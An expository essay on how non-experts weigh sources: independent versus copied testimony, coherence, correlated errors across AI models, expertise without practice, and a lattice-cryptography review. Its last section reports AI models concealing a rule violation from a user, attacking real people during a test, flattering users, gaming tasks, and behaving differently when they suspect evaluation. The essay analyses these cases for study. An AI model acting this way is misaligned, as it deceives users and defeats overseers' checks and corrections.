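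Training for accuracy doesn't necessarily remove contradictions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), by one measure, training a small model on forecasting questions reduced most kinds of contradiction, one of them by 75%, but increased contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the opposite event by 46%. Simple consistency checks can also become too easy to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on both of its consistency measures.

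### What does a second source add?

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a novice has no idea which is right. A source picks the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random, so each wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 / 9, or about 0.067. The source is therefore six times as likely to give answer A when A is right as when A is wrong (0.4 / 0.067 = 6). The novice started with odds of 1 to 9 on A and, if the source answers A, should now have odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

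A second source with the same accuracy also says A. If its errors are independent of the first source's, its report multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, or an 80% probability that A is right. If it copied the first source, it would have said A whether or not A was right, so the odds don't change.

| Reports the novice has heard | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One report | 40% |
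| Two matching reports, the second copied | 40% |
| Two matching reports, where the second source copies half of the time | 47% |
| Two matching independent reports | 80% |
| Three matching independent reports | 96% |

The third row is especially important for novices, who often don't know whether one source has copied another. A 50% chance of copying removes most of the value of the second report, because a second source that doesn't copy usually gives a different answer, so most matching reports are copies.

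Goldman gives a general proof. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their combined belief is

If X and Y both believe H, the likelihood ratio for H against not H is [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. If Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, Y still adds nothing if that percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

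Y's agreement with X is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate evidence, such as an independent experiment, or Y may have learned of the hypothesis from X but accepted it only after looking for objections X had missed and answering them. The number of people on each side is therefore a poor guide unless one knows how they formed their opinions. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them.

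The philosopher David Coady replied in 2006 that followers can add evidence even when they believe whatever their leader says, because they may have chosen the leader well. Suppose a novice thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 50% of the time. The adviser's answer to a yes/no question then has a 70% chance of being right. The novice then learns that someone believes everything this adviser says, and that this follower accepts 80% of the good advisers she considers but only 20% of the poor ones. The chance that the adviser is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the answer is right rises to 82%.

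Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on the same source usually watch for signs that it is unreliable and would stop believing it if they noticed any. Their agreement is therefore some evidence of truth, even though they depend on the same source.

Neither reply refutes Goldman's formula. Lackey's careful followers meet Goldman's condition, because they are less likely to agree when the source is wrong. Coady's example works because the novice doesn't know how good the adviser is, and the woman's choice is evidence of it. Once the novice has taken that choice into account, the woman's agreement on each new question adds nothing. The replies do show that dependence is a matter of degree, and that a novice shouldn't ignore everyone who learned something from someone else.

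### Can claims support one another?

A detective may believe a story because its parts fit together, even if each part comes from a doubtful witness. Philosophers call this fit coherence, and coherentists think it is what justifies our beliefs. In the standard example, which the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946, several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story. Nobody would believe any one of them alone, but their agreement makes the story very probable.

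Lewis's example works only if the witnesses are independent and each has some initial credibility, meaning that a witness is more likely to give a report if it is true than if it is false. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement could make a story probable even without initial credibility. The ten-answer example suggests otherwise. If both sources pick answers at random, an answer they agree on has a 10% chance of being right, the same as an answer from either source alone.

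Michael Huemer has replied that coherentists can reject an assumption behind such calculations. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and there is a 10% chance that two sources both always know the right one and a 90% chance that both always pick a wrong one at random. A single report then leaves the probability of its answer at 10%, so neither source has any credibility alone. But if they agree, the chance that they are right rises to 50%, because sources that know the answer always agree and the others agree only one time in nine. This works because the reliability of one source is linked to that of the other, and a novice would need some reason to believe in that link.

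Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in 1994, that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely that all of them are true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, but the larger set is less likely to be entirely true because it contains more claims that could be false.

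Coherentists can answer that this compares sets of different sizes. The detective mainly wants to know whether Dunnit is guilty, and discovering the twin makes guilt more likely. This answer seems right, but novices can still be misled, because an extra detail can make a story more convincing while also giving it another chance to be false.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) studied stories of the same size. In their model, independent and equally reliable sources each report one claim. Let a₀ be the initial probability that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the probability that a source reports a false claim, divided by the probability that it reports a true one. For three claims, the probability that all are true after the reports is

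a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

The table applies this to two stories that are equally probable at the start:

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| One false | 30% | 20% |
| Two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| Probability after reports from weak sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

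Story B is more probable than Story A if the sources are good, but less probable if they are weak. We could not predict both results by ranking the stories on coherence alone. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some pairs of stories cannot be ranked by coherence.

In 2005 Erik Olsson proved a stronger impossibility result. No measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent story is more probable, other things being equal, even if the witnesses are independent and have some initial credibility. Coherentists have replied that Olsson lets too many other things vary. Olsson and Stefan Schubert later explored whether coherence can instead be evidence that the witnesses are reliable.

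Lewis is still right that independent witnesses with some credibility support one another, but we can't tell how much from their story alone. Many consistent claims from a single source usually aren't independent, since one mind or model produced them all. A novelist can write a coherent account of events that never happened. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained AI models for human approval, the models' wrong arguments became more consistent.

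### Asking the same model again

AI models choose their words partly at random, so developers can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. If the answers differ in meaning, the model may be guessing. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues measured this variation with a score called semantic entropy. An AI model groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The score is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers that split evenly among five meanings score about 2.3.

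A high score is a useful warning that the model is making things up. But a model that learned a falsehood in training may repeat it every time and score 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't detect such systematic errors.

These errors can be common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. Each run collected 50 answers to one question. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. Both models are old, but a smaller check of three newer Claude models found a similar pattern.

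Agreement was a better guide on competition math problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. Random mistakes often coincide when there are four options but rarely when there are a thousand. A model may also tend to choose a certain position in the list, such as option (B). Ding found that this tendency accounted for some of the agreement, so shuffling the options between attempts helps.

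Giving copies of a model separate roles doesn't make them independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of one model trade on the answers to questions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The researchers estimated that the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### Looking for truth inside a model

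An AI model may give a false answer even if it contains information about the true one. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find that information without knowing any correct answers:

1. Write two versions of each question, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no."
2. Record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, for each version.
3. Train a "probe," a simple formula that turns activations into a probability, so that the probabilities for the two versions add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5.

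Burns and colleagues trained a probe using only consistency. They hoped it would find truth, because a statement and its opposite can't both be true. On average, the probe was somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers.

But many other properties are consistent in the same way. If a character named Alice thinks a film review is positive, she also thinks it isn't negative. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues proved that the training conditions can't separate truth from other properties with this structure. When they added Alice's opinion to the text, the probe often learned to predict her opinion instead of the truth. Critics of coherentism similarly objected that one can build many coherent sets of beliefs, most of which are false.

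Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use consistency more modestly, to find errors that two models share. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them, and we can know this without doing the arithmetic. If both accept only the claim that 61 is greater, they are also both wrong, but checking for consistency can't distinguish this from both being right.

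In tests of 15 open models, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the test sets. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes on labeled examples of both claims in each pair. These probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their remaining errors were harder to detect. On the same three test sets, when two probes both accepted a false claim, both also rejected its true opposite in 23% to 73% of cases, leaving no contradiction to find. Training a source to be consistent may therefore make it contradict itself less without making it wrong much less often. Developers who want to use contradictions as a warning sign have a reason not to train them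 away.

### When different models make the same mistake

A novice who asks AI models from different companies may not get independent opinions, because the companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

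Suppose that when both sources in the ten-answer example were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would both be right 16% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 21.6% of the time. An answer they agreed on would then have a 43% chance of being right, instead of 80%.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

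n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 judges. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%.

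Kohli's questions may exaggerate the problem. People often disagreed about them, so the models aren't obviously wrong when all nine differ from a narrow majority of people. But models share mistakes on more factual questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a novice couldn't tell which one.

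The form of the question also affects how often all models fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested models on the same difficult science questions with and without answer options. Almost no question defeated every model when options were given, but some did when they were not, and correlations between pairs of models underestimated how many. Some model will usually pick the right option from a list, perhaps by luck, but every model can miss the answer to an open question, which is the kind novices mostly ask.

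Choosing models from different companies may not make their agreement much stronger evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how correlated models' errors were when they judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini, and only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. Adding weaker models therefore provides more independent evidence, but their judgments are more likely to be wrong.

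Gorbett and colleagues show how to weigh independence against accuracy. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between model families with one type of probe, reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A novice choosing between a somewhat more independent second model and a much more accurate one should usually take the more accurate one.

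*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of its two best performers, Claude and Gemini, much lower than in the larger studies. With so few tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, so this result is weak evidence against those studies. Correlations also depend on the kind of task, so two models may share mistakes in law but not in chemistry.

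A different kind of source often provides more independent evidence, as the laboratory test on Jorie Kraus's skin cells did. Other AI models might have repeated a mistaken claim about clonazepam from the same papers, but an error in those papers would not have changed how her cells responded.

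## Can people who cannot do the work judge those who can?

A novice who can't test a claim can ask someone who knows more about the field, though often this person can't do the specialist's work either. Family doctors who can't operate help patients weigh a surgeon's advice, and science journalists who don't run experiments choose which researchers to quote.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans considered what people who cannot do a field's work can judge about it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, and had learned to discuss their work without doing any of it. Collins and Evans call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. The table compares it with three other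 kinds of expertise.

| Kind of expertise | Example | What it gives a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory | A physicist who builds detectors | Can find mistakes in the work itself |
| Interactional | A sociologist who has talked with those physicists for years | Can follow a dispute and knows whom the specialists take seriously |
| Referred | A particle physicist who manages the building of a telescope | Knows from another field how research goes wrong |
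| Technical connoisseurship | A wine critic who has never made wine | Can tell good products from bad ones |

Collins and Evans think people judge those with less expertise than themselves more reliably than those with more. A chess master can see why a beginner's move is bad, but a beginner who thinks a master's move is bad has usually missed something.

They also think reading is a poor substitute for talking to specialists. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper with a colleague that linked signals from his gravitational-wave detectors to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like any other physics paper. Physicists in the field ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's claims years earlier. Collins knew this from talking to them, but someone who had only read the journals might have thought Weber had made a discovery.

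This kind of knowledge is only as reliable as the specialists' opinions of one another. Huang's simulated scientists gave too much weight to colleagues who had early luck, and an interactional expert who learned from them would have passed on the same mistake.

### Passing as an expert

Collins, Evans and two colleagues adapted Alan Turing's imitation game to test whether talk alone can make someone fluent (*Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, 2006). A judge who has a particular ability types questions to two hidden people, one who also has it and one who pretends to. The judge has to say which is which.

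Color-blind people grow up among people who often talk about color, so the researchers expected them to pass as having normal color vision. Few people spend much time with anyone who has perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, so the researchers expected people without it to fail when they pretended to have it. Both predictions were right. Color-blind judges could also usually tell when someone with normal vision was pretending to be color-blind, which suggests that the game can expose people who lack the right experience.

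Collins then took a similar test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not decide who was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

One question was whether a detector with two arms at right angles could measure an imaginary wave that makes a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. The physicist answered yes, if one added the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. Collins answered that it depended on the direction of the source, and described where the source would have to be for the detector to miss the wave. That answer takes some reasoning about the detector as well as the right vocabulary. But the test had only nine readers and seven questions, and a longer one might have exposed Collins.

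Passing as an expert is also different from judging one. The color-blind man whose friend says one ball is red and the other green could probably pass the color test, but he can't see whether his friend is right. Similarly, nobody asked Collins to decide which of two disagreeing physicists had made a mistake, which is the kind of question novices most need help with.

### Objections

The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus doubted that talk could be enough, arguing that people understand a field's language partly through physical experience of its practice. The color-blindness results count against the strongest version of this objection, since those participants had never had the experience they were describing. A weaker version remains plausible, because a judge may need practical experience to recognize a badly run experiment from a written description.

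After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, radioactive cesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but they lasted for years, because cesium behaves differently in peaty soil than in the clay soils the scientists had used for their forecast. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also ignored what farmers knew about how their sheep grazed. Collins and Evans describe these farmers as contributory experts without certificates. Wynne replied in 2003 that this description assumes everyone agrees on the question, when part of the dispute was about who decides which questions matter. A novice who wants to know whether a particular claim is true has already chosen the question, but can still choose the wrong kind of expert to answer it.

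The claim about judging downward also seems too general. Someone who could never have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can check it with school arithmetic. Judging upward is hard mainly when the judge would have to repeat the specialist's reasoning, and easier when the work produces a result the judge can test.

The judges in the imitation game had the ability in question, so they knew what to ask. A novice can't run that test, so they can't easily tell an interactional expert from someone who has picked up a few technical terms.

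### Are language models interactional experts?

AI models acquire their fluency from text, without the years of conversation that Collins needed. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, experts on Dennett tried to pick out his answer from a set of five, the other four of which came from the model. They succeeded only about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People without a background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

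Collins doubts that language models have learned what people learn by joining a community. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), he argues that learning from the internet is different from growing up among people, and that this helps explain why models state made-up claims as fluently as facts. He does not rule out that future systems could learn more as people do.

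Other evidence suggests that a model can learn from text to judge research, not only to talk about it. In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave 171 neuroscientists and a set of language models pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with altered results. The neuroscientists picked the genuine summary 63% of the time and the models 81%. Although the models had never run an experiment, they predicted results better than people who had.

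In mathematics the question is out of date, because AI models now prove new theorems and so have contributory expertise. Someone using a chatbot could also answer an expert's written questions about gravitational waves without ever having met a physicist, so passing a test like Collins's no longer shows that a person has spent years in a field.

### Credentials and chains of trust

Novices who can't question experts often look at their degrees and licenses instead. Goldman treats these credentials as ratings by "meta-experts" and considers them a form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they think the student has mastered what they consider the fundamental methods and basic facts. A credential therefore shows that someone agrees with the examiners, which is useful only if the examiners are mostly right. Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who was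 never an expert because nobody can competently assess personality from the shape of a skull. A certificate from Gall would have shown only that its holder had learned phrenology.

American courts have dealt with this problem in more than one way. After *Frye v. United States* (1923), many courts admitted a scientific method only if specialists in its field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider other questions too, such as whether anyone had tested the method and how often it gave wrong results. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that judges would have to become amateur scientists. But a judge can understand an error rate without being able to do the science, and an error rate would expose phrenology even if phrenologists accepted it.

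People also differ in how well they use such evidence. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that philosophers who follow Goldman assume novices are competent and unbiased. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2011 that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can work out whom to believe about climate change, for example by noticing who avoids peer review. Yet some groups consistently trust climate change deniers. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out that most people already consider a source's past performance, incentives and support from others, much as Goldman recommends. The same kinds of evidence can therefore lead people to different experts.

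Trust can also pass along a chain of people, each able to judge the next, so that no one has to judge someone far above them. A patient knows from experience that a family doctor gives sound advice, the doctor knows which surgeons' patients recover, and a surgeon knows which researchers do careful work. This resembles Kitcher's indirect calibration, except that the patient judges the doctor by results instead of by opinions about medicine.

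Longer chains are less reliable, however. If each of four people has a 90% chance of choosing someone reliable, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four choose well is 0.9^4, or about 66%. A second chain of different people can help, but if the two chains lead to different answers, the novice has to find out which one went wrong.

### When no human is above the source

If an AI system surpasses every human expert, only other AI systems of similar ability or less capable humans can judge it. The other AI systems may follow its work better than people can, but they often make the same mistakes.

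People with contributory expertise can still judge the parts of the work that they can do as well as the AI can. Epoch's researchers, for example, recognized that GPT-6 Astra had mistaken a fault in its own experiment for a discovery. There will be fewer of these parts as AI systems improve. Connoisseurship should last longer, because a laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target without knowing how the AI designed it. Referred expertise should also last longer, because someone who has run drug trials knows that promising results in cells often fail in patients, and can ask for a control group whatever the drug is.

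Interactional expertise may suffer most, because it depends on a community of specialists who have tested one another's claims and formed opinions about whom to trust. If AI systems do most of the research in a field, there may be no such community to learn from. People would have to learn the field's language from the AI systems and then rely on what they had learned to judge those same systems.

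### Who judged the lattice results?

A case from November 2026 shows how people with different kinds of expertise can divide this work. Lattice cryptography protects data with math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to protect data against future quantum computers. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that both systems use. Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, on November 16 and published them on November 30.

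CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academic cryptographers, who serve in a personal capacity. Several are contributory experts on lattices. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards, so he knows them well but also has a stake in their survival. Others work mainly in neighboring fields, such as the theory of computation.

According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. This makes it much slower than attacks that cryptographers already knew about, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The new attack is faster only for much larger lattices of a certain kind. The number of steps it needs grows roughly like

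n^(c × log₂ n),

where n measures the size of the lattice's building blocks and c is a constant if the number of blocks stays the same. Both standards use n = 256. If c were 1, the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64, which would be alarming. If c were 16, it would give 2^1024. A proof about how fast the cost grows therefore doesn't tell a user whether a particular system is safe. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while n stays at 256, so the theorem doesn't directly describe how they scale.

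The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, and it did not claim to have checked the proofs. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported on December 1 that no human mathematician had independently checked them. Lean had checked that the proofs establish their formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. The panel itself mainly worked out what the attack would mean for the standards if the mathematics was right.

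CIRG reports that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in quantum attacks on lattices without the special structure, but Martin's article presents this as the panel's own finding. A reader of the article would credit 21 cryptographers with a result that depends on what a company says its model tried. The panel asked AI companies to publish what they attempt, which systems resist and how much effort they spend, which would let others assess such claims.

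Experts in neighboring fields disagreed about how important the attack was. Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, wrote *Now It Can Be Told* before the papers were public and assumed that the result was correct. Aaronson considered it a huge development and expected the field to fall back on lattices with less structure. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), an engineer who maintains widely used encryption software, called the attack completely theoretical and thought it had received too much attention. Valsorda even found it reassuring that AI companies had looked for attacks on the standards and found nothing better. Both agree that the attack doesn't threaten current systems, but Aaronson was mainly asking what it means for theory, while Valsorda was mainly asking what engineers should do.

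Most people who use encryption had to rely on someone more expert than themselves. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using NIST's post-quantum standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to replace them could lead to mistakes. Ryan, who works for a security firm, thought NIST was best placed to decide what the results meant for the standards. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

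That announcement gave no technical reasons. NIST has the relevant expertise, but it also chose the standards, and it did not say whether it had done its own analysis or relied partly on the panel's, so a novice can't tell how much NIST's agreement adds to the panel's verdict. The panel's statement is more useful to other experts because it explains roughly how many computing resources the attack needs and why, which they can check for errors.

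The chain worked much less well for a separate set of discoveries. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that AI companies privately told the US government about weaknesses in some encryption now in use, and that the government has not named the affected systems. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. Valsorda tried to identify the systems from an advisory by the NSA, the US code-making and codebreaking agency, and concluded that a common family of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. This took a kind of interactional expertise, since Valsorda had to know what the NSA normally recommends to notice what had changed. But Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's advice. Novices could compare these two informed readings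 with each other, but could not check either against the discoveries themselves.

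## What do the checks show if the source may mislead?

One member of the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice attack had helped design the standards in question, and part of the panel's statement repeated what Anthropic said about its own model. Neither fact shows the panel was wrong, but a novice has reason to ask what a source gains from being believed, and whether the usual checks still work on a source that gains by misleading people.

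### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks that if two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice with no other evidence is justified in trusting the other. Interests can also distort an honest expert's judgment. An expert witness who regularly works for the defense in one kind of lawsuit needs to give strong testimony to keep getting that work, and may come to believe that testimony.

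Goldman cites a 1999 cancer drug study that found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. This gap doesn't prove that money distorted the conclusions, since companies may mostly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well.

If money does distort conclusions, it makes praise less informative and criticism more so. Suppose an independent reviewer recommends 90% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones, while a paid reviewer recommends 98% and 80%. The independent reviewer is three times as likely to recommend a good drug as a bad one, but the paid reviewer is only 1.2 times as likely. The paid reviewer is ten times as likely to reject a bad drug as a good one (20% against 2%), compared with seven times for the independent reviewer (70% against 10%).

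Goldman points out that an expert's interests are often easier for novices to discover than other evidence. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Researchers who compete with neighboring fields for funding may all exaggerate their evidence, especially to outsiders. A field that excludes people with certain viewpoints may never gather the evidence those people would have looked for. Asking more experts in such a field doesn't help, because they share the bias, and neither does checking credentials, because the examiners share it too. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their many credentials.

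### What corresponds to interests in an AI model?

Training makes rewarded behavior more common, so a novice can ask what an AI model's training rewarded and how that differs from telling the truth. This question applies even though the model has no salary to protect and it is unclear whether it wants anything.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) presents an argument about incentives, without an experiment. It considers agents that are rewarded for completing tasks and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 10 for a detected violation. It succeeds 60% of the time if it follows the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rule earns 7 points on average and following it earns 6, so training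 favors breaking it. If the monitor catches 40%, breaking the rule earns only 5. But further training may also make the agent better at avoiding detection, so Baum thinks a better monitor would help but not solve the problem.

People's approval is another common reward, and it can conflict with the truth. Wen and colleagues found that approval training made wrong answers more convincing. Developers have a similar conflict, because they earn money when people keep using a model, whether or not it is right. If several companies reward approval, their chatbots may all be biased in the same direction, like the experts in Goldman's biased field, and a second company's chatbot might repeat the first one's flattery.

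### Error, flattery and deception

Some false answers are plain errors, which don't depend on what the user wants to hear or on whether anyone is checking. Artificial Analysis measured high rates of wrong guesses, most of which are probably plain errors. A track record can show how common such errors are.

Flattery shifts an answer toward what the user believes or hopes. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A novice can test for flattery by asking in two separate conversations whether a drug is safe, once as someone who hopes it is and once as someone who doubts it. A verdict that changes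 with the user's opinion is poor evidence about the drug, though one that stays the same could still be wrong.

An answer is deceptive only if the model has information that it is false or misleading. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a possible case in an agent from an official Google tutorial. After a software tool returned something unexpected, the model wrote in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. Without the written reasoning, an observer might have taken this for a mistake.

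A case from July 2026 is harder to classify. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

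A model that engages in motivated reasoning may be closer to Goldman's sincere but biased expert than to a liar. Baum argues that reward can favor such reasoning even when nobody grades it, because it leads to actions that earn rewards. A novice therefore may not be able to predict what a model will do from its correct answer to a direct question.

Overconfidence and cheating may also be related. *why do models task game* compares models' attempts to game coding tasks with their confident answers about a software tool that doesn't exist. It suggests that both could come from a general tendency to bluff, or from another shared cause, such as the developer's priorities.

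### When a clean record means little

A source that is reliable on checkable claims can be unreliable on others without meaning to mislead. A strategic source creates a further problem because it behaves differently when it expects to be checked.

Suppose an honest source is always right, while a strategic source answers falsely 5% of the time when it expects no check and never when it expects one. A novice verifies 100 answers and finds no errors. If the strategic source recognizes none of the checks, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the result favors honesty by about 170 to 1. If it recognizes every check, it is certain to pass, and the result doesn't distinguish it from an honest source.

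If it recognizes a share s of the checks, n clean results favor honesty by

1 / (1 − 0.05 × (1 − s))^n.

| Share of checks the source recognizes | How strongly 100 clean checks favor honesty | Clean checks needed to reach 170 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 to 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 13 to 1 | about 200 |
| 90% | 1.7 to 1 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |

A novice usually doesn't know which row applies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a strategic source would recognize every check and a 90% chance that it would recognize none. Then 100 clean checks favor honesty by 9.5 to 1, and even a million would favor it by no more than 10 to 1. At that point, disguising the checks better is more useful than doing more of them.

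Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, an experimental model considered using code despite an instruction not to. It first wrote that nobody could know, then that they would know, and decided to obey.

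The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model recognized 96% of tests. A model that suspected a test in every conversation, including those with real users, couldn't tell tests from real conversations. If it always behaved well when it suspected a test, it would behave well with users too. To use the table, testers need to know how much more often a model suspects a test when it is being tested than when it is talking with real users.

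The table also depends on the assumption that a source behaves better when it expects a check. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 instead attacked people after concluding that they were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated.

### Can written reasoning expose a strategic source?

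Reading a model's written reasoning could show whether it is behaving strategically. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect way to detect misbehavior and warns that it could be fragile.

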